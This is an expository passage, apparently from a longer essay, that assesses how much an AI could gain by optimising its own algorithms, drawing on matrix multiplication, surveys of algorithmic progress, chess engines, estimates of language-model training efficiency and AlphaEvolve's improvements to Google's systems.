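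Memory traffic is one such overhead. Nvidia's H100, a chip widely used for AI, can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second in its matrix units and move about 3.35 trillion bytes a second to or from its main memory. At these speeds, the ordinary method needs 139 microseconds of arithmetic to multiply two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices. One level of Strassen saves 17 microseconds of that, but its 18 block additions take about 135 microseconds if the program reads and writes main memory for each one. The time saved grows faster than the time spent on additions as matrices get larger, and on this rough calculation the two are equal at about 32,000 rows. A program can avoid much of the traffic by adding blocks while loading them, but this makes the code more complicated.

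The chip's design also favours the ordinary method. Its matrix units multiply small blocks and add the results to a running total in a single instruction. Strassen's extra additions have to run on general-purpose circuits that are many times slower.

Rounding can also make Strassen's method inaccurate. Take *a* = *h* = 100 and *b* = *f* = 0.01, and suppose the chip keeps three significant digits. The ordinary method correctly gives *af* + *bh* = 1 + 1 = 2. In Strassen's method, *f* − *h* is −99.99, which rounds to −100, so M₃ is −10,000. Similarly, *a* + *b* rounds to 100, so M₅ is 10,000. Their sum is 0 instead of 2. The 16-bit numbers common in AI training hold only two to three significant digits, so this can be a serious problem when entries differ greatly in size.

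In 2022, DeepMind rewarded AlphaTensor for finding methods that ran fast on a particular chip, instead of methods that used few multiplications. It reported speed-ups of 10–20% on large matrices. Part of that gain may reflect how well the compiler handled the ordinary method used as the baseline.

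## How common large gains are across computing

Plasma simulation and linear programming became standard examples of algorithmic progress because their gains were large. People rarely graph problems on which decades of research achieved little. Grace warned about this selection bias in 2013 and gave the SCaLeS report, the source of the plasma graph, as an example. The same report cites simplified models of magnets, where faster computers gave a factor of 1,000 between 1970 and 1995 and better algorithms gave a further factor of ten million.

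The bias can be large, judging by Grace's data on SAT solvers. João Marques-Silva, a SAT researcher, picked a set of formulas to illustrate fast progress. On one of them, a 1994 solver took 311 seconds and a 1996 solver took 0.02 seconds, a gain of more than 15,000 times in two years. In the SAT competitions, which give a less selective sample, the gains were much smaller. For 189 industrial and handcrafted problems that appeared in consecutive competitions between 2007 and 2011, the best time fell by 35% on average over two years, a gain of about 1.5 times. Progress may also have slowed between the 1990s and 2007, but that probably doesn't explain such a wide gap. Even Marques-Silva's list includes a formula that no solver from 1994 to 2008 could finish within his time limit.

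### More than a hundred algorithm families

In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021), Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson of MIT reduced this bias by choosing problems before measuring how much the algorithms for them had improved. They took eleven fields that leading computer science departments teach, from cryptography to bioinformatics, and looked for one textbook in each field for every decade since the 1960s. From the 57 textbooks they found, they identified 113 families of algorithms, where a family is all the methods that solve one problem. They then traced the families' histories through more than 1,137 research papers.

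Sherry and Thompson counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if it lowered the formula for the worst-case number of operations. They calculated the gain at a chosen problem size and converted it to a yearly rate:

yearly improvement = (operations of the first algorithm / operations of the best)^(1/*t*) − 1

Here *t* is the number of years over which the family could have improved, starting no earlier than 1940.

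One of the algorithm families finds the run of neighbouring numbers in a list that has the largest sum. In 1977 Ulf Grenander solved this by adding up every possible run, which takes about *n*³ operations for a list of *n* numbers. In 1982 Jay Kadane found a method that goes through the list once, keeping a running total and resetting it to zero whenever it becomes negative, because a negative start can only lower the sum of what follows. The gain is *n*³/*n* = *n*², which is a million for a list of a thousand numbers and a trillion for a list of a million. Over the 44 years from 1977 to 2021, these gains average 37% and 87% a year.

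The table gives the results for all the families that Sherry and Thompson could compare. They measured hardware progress by the average growth in a standard processor benchmark from 1978 to 2017. The last column shows the median rate compounded over 40 years.

| Problem size | Families that improved faster than hardware | Median gain per year | Median rate over 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18% | 6% | 10 times |
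| 1 million | 30% | 15% | 270 times |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% | 19,000 times |

Improvement varied widely across families. Just under half barely improved after the first algorithm, even at large problem sizes, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year. The median family is therefore only just outside the group that barely improved, so a slightly different list of problems could change the median a lot.

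In the families in the 14%, the first algorithms took exponential time and later ones don't. One example is choosing the best order in which to multiply a chain of matrices. *A Metastudy of Algorithm Lower Bounds* (Liu, 2021) describes a chain of three matrices where one order takes 432 multiplications and the other takes 280. The number of possible orders grows exponentially with the length of the chain, but later methods find the best one in about *n* log *n* operations. No computer could have finished checking every order for a chain of a thousand matrices, so nobody was doing it. Gains like this make new tasks possible, but they don't reduce the computation people were already doing. An AI that already runs at a tolerable speed probably has few such gains left to make in its own code.

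In nearly half of these families, nobody has done much better than the first attempt, at least by this measure. This is relevant to the LessWrong commenter's argument that people rarely find the best algorithm for a complicated problem on the first attempt. Some of these families may have had little attention, but often there is no room for improvement. Liu compared the best algorithm in each of the 113 families with the best lower bound and found that 64% were already optimal, apart from constant factors. For another 15%, any remaining gain is smaller than a factor of *n*. Some of the bounds depend on unproven conjectures, though most computer scientists believe them.

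Improvements were also rare. Between 1940 and 2019, a problem whose best algorithm took about *n*³ operations had a 1.55% chance per year of getting one that took about *n*². The share of families that improved fell from 33% in the 1970s to 7% in the 2010s.

### What the formulas leave out

The formulas omit constant factors. To test whether this distorted their results, Sherry and Thompson counted the steps in published descriptions of the first and last algorithms, which they could do for 65% of the families. Including the constants barely changed the gains. But complicated algorithms tend to have large constants, and their steps are also the hardest to count. For example, the survey treats the record methods for matrix multiplication as progress, although nobody uses them.

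Worst-case formulas can also hide progress. Integer programming still takes exponential time in the worst case, and Sherry and Thompson counted a move from one exponential formula to another as no improvement. Their rule would therefore exclude the 50-fold gain that Koch and colleagues measured in integer programming solvers. Some of the algorithm families that appear not to have improved may have become much faster on practical problems.

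The survey also excluded algorithms that give only approximate answers. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) covers these for nearly the same list, now 118 problems. In the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest route through one set of 85,900 stops took 136 years of processor time. An approximate method can find a route through 100,000 stops in minutes, and that route is guaranteed to be at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest.

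Few of the 118 problems gained much from approximation. About 20% had an approximate algorithm with a significantly better formula for running time. When Li and colleagues calculated speed-ups for particular problem sizes and error limits, 85–90% of the problems gained nothing noticeable, several gained more than 1,000% a year, and very few were in between. They included only methods whose error had been analysed mathematically. Engineers often use shortcuts without such analysis, so the share of problems with a useful shortcut is probably higher.

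Memory use improved even less often than speed. *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory* (Rome, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that in nearly 80% of 118 algorithm families, no later algorithm had a better formula for memory use than the first. In 17% of the families, programmers now have to choose between the fastest algorithm and the one that needs the least memory. This matters for programs that spend most of their time fetching data.

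### Six domains compared with hardware

Grace, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, looked at measured performance instead of formulas. She covered six domains: SAT, chess and Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, operations research (which includes integer programming) and machine learning. Her often-quoted estimate that gains from algorithms were 50–100% as large as gains from hardware draws more on some of these domains than on others.

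Progress varied widely between domains. Integer programming solvers roughly doubled in speed every year, while the time SAT solvers needed fell by around 10% a year. The largest number factored grew by about 5.5 digits a year, but the computing time used to set these records also grew about 10,000-fold over two decades, so Grace couldn't tell how much algorithms had contributed. In machine learning, she found steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy. AI Impacts, a research group that republished her results, noted in 2017 that progress in machine learning had since sped up.

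The comparison with hardware therefore comes mainly from physics simulation, chess and Go, and the physics graphs were chosen to show progress. Grace called her paper a collection of first glances.

It is also odd that progress in hardware and progress in algorithms, which are so different, have been about the same size. Robin Hanson suggested in *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms* that programmers may always have plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms but need faster computers to try them out. If so, part of the historical gain from algorithms depended on hardware growth, and we shouldn't expect an AI working on a fixed set of chips to match it.

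### Chess on fixed hardware

Chess is the closest of these domains to general problem-solving, because a program has to choose good actions in positions it has never seen. A chess engine searches through possible moves and replies, and uses an evaluation function to score the positions it reaches. Elo ratings measure players' strength. A player rated *D* points above an opponent is expected to score 1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400)) points per game, counting a draw as half a point, so a player with a 200-point lead should score about 76%.

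Chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year over the four decades before 2013, and Grace's noisy data were consistent with hardware supplying about half of that gain. One way to separate hardware's contribution from software's is to give an old engine more computation until it plays as well as a new one. The 2021 LessWrong post *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* did this with Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, using version 3 from 2013 and version 13 from 2021. Unlike version 3, version 13 evaluates positions with a small neural network.

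Version 3 needed about 32 times as much computation to match version 13. Over the same eight years, good desktop processors went from searching 10 million positions a second to 78 million, a factor of about eight. Better software was therefore equivalent to five doublings of computation, compared with three from better hardware.

Hardware's share of the gain is less clear in Elo points. Eight times as much computation raised version 3 by 189 points. The two versions are 379 points apart on a rating list that compares many engines, so hardware accounts for half the gap. When Stockfish's developers test versions against each other, the gap is 631 points, and hardware accounts for 30%. The user's games were all 30 seconds or shorter, so the result may not hold for longer ones.

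Elo points are also a poor unit for computation because the amount of computation needed to gain a point varies. For *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, the same user repeatedly halved the computation available to Stockfish 8. A 32-fold cut lowered its rating by 205 points when it started from 17.5 million positions per move, but by 1,074 points when it started from 137,000. An improvement equivalent to 32 times the computation would therefore look much larger on a slow computer than on a fast one.

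Neural networks produced a large part of the recent gain. *SF wiki exploration*, a forum post that quotes Stockfish's documentation, puts the old handwritten evaluation about 250 points below the neural one. Stockfish's developers removed the old code in August 2023.

A neural network normally takes much longer to evaluate a position than a handwritten formula does, which would leave less time for searching. Stockfish avoids most of this extra work, according to SPEC's description of its *706.stockfish_r* benchmark. Nearly all of the network is in its first layer, and one move changes only a few pieces, so the program updates that layer's previous result instead of recalculating it. It recalculates only the small later layers and still searches millions of positions a second.

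The 32-fold figure covers only the computation that the engines used while playing. Developers also use computation to train networks and to run the many fast games that test each change. Some of the apparent improvement in software therefore came from having more hardware during development.

The best algorithm also depends on the hardware. Engines built around a larger neural network, such as Leela Chess Zero, can beat conventional ones on modern machines. But in *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), the same user estimated that Leela Chess Zero would reach only about 3,000 points on a 200 MHz Pentium from the 1990s, a level that Stockfish 8 reached with half the computation.

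Over a longer period, the gain from chess software is larger but still limited. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 specialised chess chips, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. The user first estimated that Stockfish 8 could have played at Kasparov's level on a 1994 desktop computer, then revised the year to 1997. In practice, desktop engines reached that level only in about 2006. The user estimated modern software's whole advantage at two to three orders of magnitude of computation and guessed that it would stay below three on such slow machines.

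### A system made of many algorithms

Suppose a system has many parts, and part *i* takes a fraction *fᵢ* of the running time and becomes *sᵢ* times faster. Amdahl's law then gives

speed-up of the whole = 1 / (*f*₁/*s*₁ + *f*₂/*s*₂ + …)

The parts that improve least dominate this result, whereas the parts that improve most dominate an ordinary average.

For example, a system might have 100 parts that each take the same amount of time. In line with Sherry and Thompson's shares, 48 parts stay the same and 14 become a billion times faster. The other 38 become a thousand times faster, which is a generous assumption. The average speed-up of a part is 140 million, but the whole system becomes only 2.1 times faster because the 48 unchanged parts still take 48% of the original time.

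That example assumes that each part starts with the first algorithm anyone found for its problem. A part that already uses the best published algorithm can improve further only if someone finds a better one. The example also assumes that the parts take equal shares of the running time. If the parts with the most room for improvement also take the most time, the system gains far more. But engineers try to fix the slowest parts first, so those that are still slow after years of this work are likely to be hard to improve.

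A system that spends nearly all its time on one kind of calculation is closer to a single draw from the distribution. It would have a nearly 50% chance of gaining almost nothing and about a one-in-seven chance of gaining enormously. Neural networks come close to this case, and better formulas for matrix multiplication have so far helped them little.

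## Training language models

Developers now need far less computation to train a neural network to a given standard than they did ten years ago, because they have changed what the network computes and what it learns from.

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of one. In pre-training, a program adjusts the network's parameters, the learned numbers in its matrices, to improve its predictions on a huge body of text. In post-training, developers teach the model to follow instructions and reason through problems. They measure training computation by counting the arithmetic operations in the whole run. They usually measure the success of pre-training by the loss, which is lower when the model predicts unseen text better. The loss can't fall to zero, because text isn't perfectly predictable.

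Loss falls smoothly as computation grows. Researchers can therefore train one design at several sizes, draw a curve through the results and read off how much computation the design needs for any given loss. If an old design needs 10²² operations to reach some loss and a new one needs 2 × 10²¹, the new design has a compute-equivalent gain of 5. In the simplest model of progress, capability depends only on one product, the effective compute:

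effective compute = *A* × *T*

Here *T* is the number of operations in training and *A* is algorithmic efficiency. Researchers don't observe *A* directly, so they record *T* and the model's performance, and attribute to *A* any improvement that *T* doesn't explain. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, compare this to how economists estimate productivity, as the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital don't explain. The estimate of *A* therefore also includes the effects of better data and any error in estimating *T*. Faster chips don't affect the estimate, as long as *T* counts operations and not hours or dollars.

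In an early measurement of this kind, Hernandez and Brown retrained 15 published image-recognition models in 2020 and found that matching the performance of AlexNet, a network from 2012, took 44 times less computation by 2019. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains why such figures depend on the performance target. An old design can reach an easy target with a little more computation, so the newer algorithms appear to add little. It might need an enormous amount to reach a hard target, in which case the newer algorithms appear to account for nearly all of the improvement.

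### Shifting the curve or changing its slope

The product *A* × *T* assumes that an innovation multiplies efficiency by the same factor at every size of training run. Such an innovation would shift the whole curve sideways on a graph of performance against the logarithm of computation. But an innovation can also make the curve steeper, in which case the gain is scale-dependent and increases with the size of the run.

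Suppose a new method makes a training run of 10²⁰ operations as good as a run twice the size with the old method, and a run of 10²⁴ operations as good as one 20 times the size. If companies make their runs four times larger every year, they take between six and seven years to get from 10²⁰ to 10²⁴ operations. The measured gain from the method grows from a factor of 2 to a factor of 20 in that time, or about 40% a year. Someone who assumed that gains don't depend on scale would report steady algorithmic progress, although nobody had improved the method since it was invented. A university laboratory that stayed at 10²⁰ operations would gain a factor of 2 when it adopted the method and nothing more in later years.

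Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme version, in which capability equals the smaller of *A* and *T*, multiplied by *T*. If *A* is 100 and *T* is 10, capability is 10 × 10 = 100. Making the algorithms ten times better leaves capability at 100, because *T* is still the smaller number, while making the training run ten times larger raises it to 100 × 100 = 10,000.

### Estimates of the yearly rate

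*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, gives the most quoted estimate. They analysed hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a formula that predicts loss from a model's size, the amount of training text and the year, with each year equivalent to a fixed percentage increase in size and text. They estimated that the computation needed to reach a given loss fell about threefold a year, or roughly 22,000-fold over the period. This figure is now mainly of historical interest because it covers only pre-training and ends before companies began training models to reason at length.

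The estimate is also less certain than its frequent use suggests. Epoch AI's 2026 review, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5- to 64-fold a year, based on updated data. Ho, who wrote the review, also accepts researcher Parker Whitfill's criticism that the formula treats every company as having equally good methods at any given time. If companies with better methods also trained larger models, the fit can confuse the effects of better methods with those of model size. Ho wrote that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower.

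Researchers who want to compare models by ability instead of loss have another problem, because models soon score close to 100% on any one test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got around this by combining 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. They gave each model a capability and each test a difficulty, so that a model scores 50% on a test whose difficulty equals its capability. They then assumed that

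capability = *k* × ln(training computation) + *b*

*k* measures the benefit from more computation, and *b* measures the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of *k* comes from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained the models within each generation by the same recipe but at different sizes. The average *k* was 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. Achieving the same improvement through computation alone would require multiplying the computation by *e*^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, so training efficiency rose roughly sixfold a year.

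That estimate depends heavily on the 12 Llama models. The first two generations give fourfold and fivefold gains a year, while Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold. A low *k* means that extra computation helps little, so more of the improvement must come from algorithms and data. Allowing for statistical error as well, Ho and colleagues put the range at 1- to 50-fold. They had too few models to test for scale-dependent gains, so they ruled them out by assuming that *k* stays the same over time.

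The highest estimates instead measure how quickly developers can reduce the computation needed to match an earlier leading model. In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compared models using an index that averages ten tests. For each of several scores on the index, Scher fitted a trend line to the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less training computation than any earlier model. The required computation fell 16-fold a year on the median line and nearly 60-fold on a weighted average of the lines. After considering other evidence, Scher settled on about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

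The individual lines varied from twofold to 30,000-fold a year. The steepest line starts with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached a similar score with roughly a tenth of the estimated training computation. Training did not become ten times more efficient in that week, so the gap must come from differences between the companies or errors in the estimates. In reply to a critic, Scher removed Grok 3 and the largest Llama model, which lowered the weighted average to 44-fold and left the median at 16-fold.

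Catching up is easier than leading, because followers know the goal is achievable and can train on the leading model's output. Higher running costs also offset some of the savings in training. Scher compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba, released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one took about a tenth as much computation to train and scored higher, but it produces so many more tokens per answer that it costs more to use.

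Epoch AI's review gives a best guess of tenfold a year for all training, including post-training, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training computation as GPT-3, from 2020, but did much better on a widely used knowledge test, which suggests a lower gain of two- to fivefold a year. Ho also finds the implications of his own guess hard to believe. At tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which OpenAI released almost six years earlier, in 2019, although the two designs look fairly similar.

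| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training, 2012–2023, judged by loss | 3 | 1.5–64 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Leading models, judged by many tests | 6 | 1–50 |
| Scher (2025) | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16–60 | 2–200 |
| Epoch AI (2026) | All training, best guess | 10 | 2–50 |

The later estimates are higher partly because they include some post-training, which made models much better at reasoning tests. Companies also train their models with popular tests in mind, so scores can rise faster than general ability. The estimates have wide ranges because computation, algorithms and data all improved over the same years, which makes their effects hard to separate, and because companies often don't disclose how much computation they used.

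All four ranges include everything from twofold to fiftyfold a year, so the estimates don't contradict one another, but they leave the annual rate very uncertain. Over five years, a twofold annual gain compounds to a factor of 32, and a fiftyfold one to more than 300 million.

Other figures near threefold a year provide less support than they seem to. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three that closely agree: Epoch AI's estimate for training, a guess of about fourfold by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and a figure based on the falling price of using finished models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The third figure is about running models rather than training them, and efficiency could improve quickly in one and slowly in the other.

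### Removing innovations one at a time

None of these estimates shows which innovations produced the gains. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without particular innovations to look for the ones that did.

The largest change in design over the period was the move from LSTMs to transformers. An LSTM processes text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of the earlier tokens. A transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017, can compare each token directly with all the earlier ones. Gundlach and colleagues took a modern transformer with only 3.6 million parameters, replaced one component at a time with an alternative, and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same loss.

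| Component | What it does | Gain over the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each layer, not after | Keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range | 1.87 |
| AdamW, not plain gradient descent | Decides how to adjust the parameters | 1.67 |
| Rotary position encoding, not sinusoidal | Gives the network the order of the tokens | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, not GeLU | Adds a simple non-linear step between multiplications | 1.17 |
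| Choice of learning-rate schedule | Sets how the size of the adjustments changes during training | under 1.05 |

The gains from separate improvements didn't multiply. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four of the improvements together, efficiency fell by a factor of 1.33, not the 3.55 predicted by multiplying the single-component results. For the whole step from an LSTM to a modern transformer, the predicted factor was 21.7 and the measured factor was 7.9. The researchers suggest that an old component may work worse in a modern design than in its original one, so restoring it alone exaggerates its replacement's value. The nine orders of magnitude in Jardin and Keyes's fusion roadmap depended on multiplying separate gains in the same way.

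Gundlach and colleagues then added rough figures from other studies for improvements they couldn't easily test: a 2-fold gain from mixture-of-experts designs, which use only some of the parameters for each token; 3-fold from better data; and 1.6-fold from better ways of dividing text into tokens. Multiplying everything gives a gain of about 76-fold, which may be too high, since their experiments show that gains overlap. Ho and colleagues estimated a 22,000-fold gain for 2012 to 2023, about 290 times as large.

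A separate experiment on a larger but still small model also found a modest gain. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a guest article for Epoch AI, describes work by a University of Chicago team on a version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Layer normalisation, rotary position encoding and FlashAttention (a way of comparing tokens that moves less data in and out of memory) together gave a gain of about 3.5. Gundlach and colleagues note that FlashAttention saves time and energy without reducing the number of operations, so part of the 3.5 may be a gain in speed rather than the saving in computation that the other studies measure.

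### Why large models may have gained more

To explain the missing factor of 290, Gundlach and colleagues tested whether the gains grow with scale. They trained transformers with up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with up to 20.5 million, and fitted the results to

loss − 1.9 = constant × *C*^(−*α*)

Here *C* is the training computation and 1.9 is the estimated loss that no model can avoid. The exponent *α* was 0.093 for the modern transformer, so ten times the computation cut the avoidable loss by 19%. For a transformer with older components, *α* was 0.089 and the cut was 18.5%, so the newer components shifted the curve but barely changed its slope. For the LSTM, *α* was 0.067 and the cut was only 14%.

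Because of that difference in slope, the transformer's advantage grows with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reduce the avoidable loss to 3.4, and 29 times as much to reduce it to 2.5. With these exponents, the advantage roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in the size of the training run. Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical size for notable models in 2023, gave an early transformer a 352-fold gain over an LSTM.

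The second scale-dependent gain came from dividing computation differently between model size and the amount of training text. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a developer with a fixed amount of computation can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra computation into a larger model. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind showed that model size and the amount of text should grow at about the same rate as computation increases, and trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate it.

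Gundlach and colleagues compare the two recommendations with a formula from the Chinchilla research, in which *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28

With a budget of 10²³ operations, the 2020 rule gives a model with about 220 billion parameters and 75 billion tokens of text. The size term is then 0.06 and the text term 0.37, so the model is far too large for that amount of text. The Chinchilla rule gives about 15 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens, which changes the terms to 0.14 and 0.17 and lowers the total avoidable loss from 0.43 to 0.31. Training by the Chinchilla rule would reach an avoidable loss of 0.43 with about a seventh of the budget.

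By the same formulas, the gain from the Chinchilla rule is about 1.2 at 10²⁰ operations, 3.7 at the 2023 run size and nearly 18 at 10²⁴. These figures assume that developers followed the 2020 rule before 2022, but nobody knows how many did.

The complete estimate for 2023 is 352 × 3.7 × 2.6, or about 3,360, with the 2.6 covering mixture-of-experts designs and smaller innovations. This equals 11.7 doublings, of which 8.5 come from the transformer, 1.9 from the Chinchilla rule and 1.4 from everything else. The two scale-dependent changes therefore account for 88% of the doublings. Spread over 2012 to 2023, the total is about 2.1-fold a year, compared with nearly threefold in the earlier estimate. The remaining 6.5-fold gap could come from better data, innovations that Gundlach and colleagues didn't test, or errors in either estimate.

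The extrapolation is the weakest part of the argument. The largest LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ operations, so Gundlach and colleagues extended the curve by about five orders of magnitude. When they held the result measured at 10¹⁶ operations fixed and changed the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. Researchers have also spent much less time learning to train large LSTMs well than large transformers, so better settings might make the LSTM's curve steeper. Cunningham and colleagues write that the experiments show "conclusively" that the simple *A* × *T* model is wrong. The difference in slope is clear for small models, but its size at the scale of modern training runs is a guess.

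Other evidence suggests some innovations matter more in larger models. Josephson gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a transformer needs. Its inventor tested it in 2019 on small models, where memory wasn't a serious problem, and it seemed to offer little. It became important once models grew. Researchers who can run only small experiments may therefore reject the methods that would help large models most.

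Because the gains from some algorithms grow with scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a company that adds mixture-of-experts to its transformers, then trains a larger model every year without changing the design. Its efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, but it stays twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer. On this account, a system with fixed hardware would not get the part of past progress that came from growing training runs.

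This doesn't prove that progress needs growing computation. Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because their companies were planning them. If computation had stayed fixed, researchers would have had more reason to look for methods that work at a constant size. Ho notes in Epoch AI's review that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation, which scale-dependent algorithms can't easily explain.

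### Better data

Better training data could explain that recent improvement. Developers once trained models on largely unfiltered web pages. They now remove poor text, adjust the mix of subjects and add synthetic data, which is text that other models have written, often to teach a particular skill. According to Epoch AI's review, the researcher Beren Millidge makes the best case that these changes produced most of the measured progress. Ho suggests that "algorithmic progress" may be the wrong name for it.

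Part of Millidge's evidence is how much companies spend on data. Surge AI, which sells training data, had revenue of more than a billion dollars, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions. This spending shows that companies expect data to help, but it doesn't measure how much data helps.

Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one's output, gives more direct evidence. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of BERT's abilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of its training computation. That 33-fold saving excludes the computation used to train BERT. If training BERT takes 100 units and training DistilBERT takes 3, the first copy of DistilBERT takes 103. Distillation saves computation when someone has already trained the large model for another purpose. It could help an AI do its present work with less hardware, but it doesn't by itself show how to train a more capable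 system with the same computation.

Measured gains from better web text are smaller. DataComp-LM, a large comparison cited by Gundlach and colleagues, claims a tenfold gain in training efficiency for its own filtered collection, but most of the older web collections it compared were within a factor of three of one another. Developers may also be able to make the gain from filtering only once. Cunningham and colleagues think data for post-training has more room to grow, partly because AI systems could help produce it, for example by designing practice problems that a program can mark automatically.

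Data quality probably doesn't explain everything either. In 2025, Ho and colleagues still found sixfold yearly progress after excluding models they knew to be distilled, although companies don't always disclose distillation. In their 2024 study, most of the gain seemed to come from learning more from each token, which would be consistent with data playing a large role. But small changes to the fitting procedure could reverse that result, so Ho considers it weak evidence.

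A self-optimising AI would have to find or produce better training material, not just choose better algorithms, to get the gains that come from better data. It would then have to retrain itself, which also takes computation.

### The 700-fold figure for GPT-2

Cunningham and colleagues also write that algorithmic progress reduced the training time needed to match GPT-2's pre-training loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

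They give no source for the number and don't say whether they removed the effect of better hardware. Training time falls when chips become faster or a developer uses more of them, even if the algorithm stays the same. A fall in cost would also depend on the price of using the chips. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) avoids this confusion by using one growth factor for hardware and another for algorithms and data. The product of the two is the growth in what a fixed budget can achieve.

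If the 700 includes hardware, the share left for algorithms and data could be much smaller. Gundlach and colleagues take Moore's law to mean a 32-fold improvement in ten years, which is about 11-fold in seven. Dividing 700 by 11 leaves a factor of about 60, or 1.8-fold a year. With or without this adjustment, the rate is well below Epoch AI's guess of tenfold a year, but the GPT-2 figure covers only pre-training and a model that is small by current standards.

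## AI systems that improve the software they run on

Until recently, human researchers found almost every improvement in how language models train. Since about 2024, AI systems have also found some, in the programs that schedule, train and run AI models. These cases are closer to what the LessWrong commenter imagined than any older example, although people still choose which program to improve and decide what counts as better. Most of the figures come from the companies that built the systems, and outsiders can't easily check them.

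### How AlphaEvolve searches

AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind system that found the 48-multiplication method for 4 × 4 matrices, looks for better programs by trial and selection. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) explain that an engineer supplies a complete program, which can be crude, and marks the parts the system may change. The engineer also writes an evaluator, a function that runs any version of the program and returns a score.

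AlphaEvolve keeps every version it has tried in a database. In each round it picks one version to improve and several others as inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores. A language model replies with edits, each consisting of a passage of existing code and its replacement. AlphaEvolve applies the edits, runs the evaluator and stores the new version with its score. The original system used two Gemini models, a fast one that proposed many edits and a stronger one that occasionally proposed better ones.

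Testing a candidate program can take far more computation than writing it, up to about 100 computing hours. AlphaEvolve therefore gives each candidate small, easy tests first and drops those that do badly. It also keeps a variety of programs, because a version that scores slightly worse may lead to a much better one several changes later. The program that searched for matrix multiplication methods took 15 successive changes to develop.

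Novikov and colleagues removed parts of AlphaEvolve's design one at a time to see which mattered. Results on the matrix problem got worse when the models had to start from the original program every time, and also when a single small model wrote all the proposals. The second result suggests that a better Gemini would make AlphaEvolve better at improving Gemini.

The method works only where a program can score the results, and setting that up takes human work. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes using AlphaEvolve to design probes for safety research. Probes are small classifiers that read a neural network's internal activity. One large run generated and tested about 2,500 designs. The researchers first had to design the test environment and try a small run. They then had to clear bottlenecks in the computing pipeline and find out why scores on fresh data lagged behind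 the scores AlphaEvolve was optimising. They also repeated each evaluation with different random seeds to avoid mistaking luck for progress.

### Scheduling Google's data centres

A computing job needs both processor time and memory. If a machine has run out of one, whatever remains of the other sits idle. Google's scheduler, Borg, tries to avoid this when it assigns jobs to machines, and AlphaEvolve found a better rule for ranking the machines that could take a job:

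score = −(*c* + *m* + *c*/*m* + *m*/*c*)

Here *c* is the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and *m* is the share of its free memory. Suppose a job needs 2 processor cores and 8 gigabytes of memory. On a machine with 4 cores and 16 gigabytes free, *c* and *m* are both 0.5 and the score is −3. On a machine with 2.5 cores and 40 gigabytes free, *c* is 0.8, *m* is 0.2 and the score is −5.25. The rule ranks the first machine higher, and that machine would still have room for another job of the same size. The second machine would have 32 gigabytes of memory left but only half a core, so few jobs could use that memory.

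AlphaEvolve developed the rule in a simulator built from past workloads, starting from the rule Google already used. Google tested the result on more recent workloads before adopting it everywhere. According to measurements after deployment, the rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the computing resources in Google's fleet. Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), reported that the rule had been in production for more than a year. In a fleet of a million machines, 0.7% would equal 7,000 machines, but it is a speed-up of only 1.007 times.

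In a third project, AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chips (TPUs), and Google put the change into an upcoming chip. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that later design tools independently caught the same improvement, so the project had less effect than its adoption suggests.

### A faster kernel and 1% less training time

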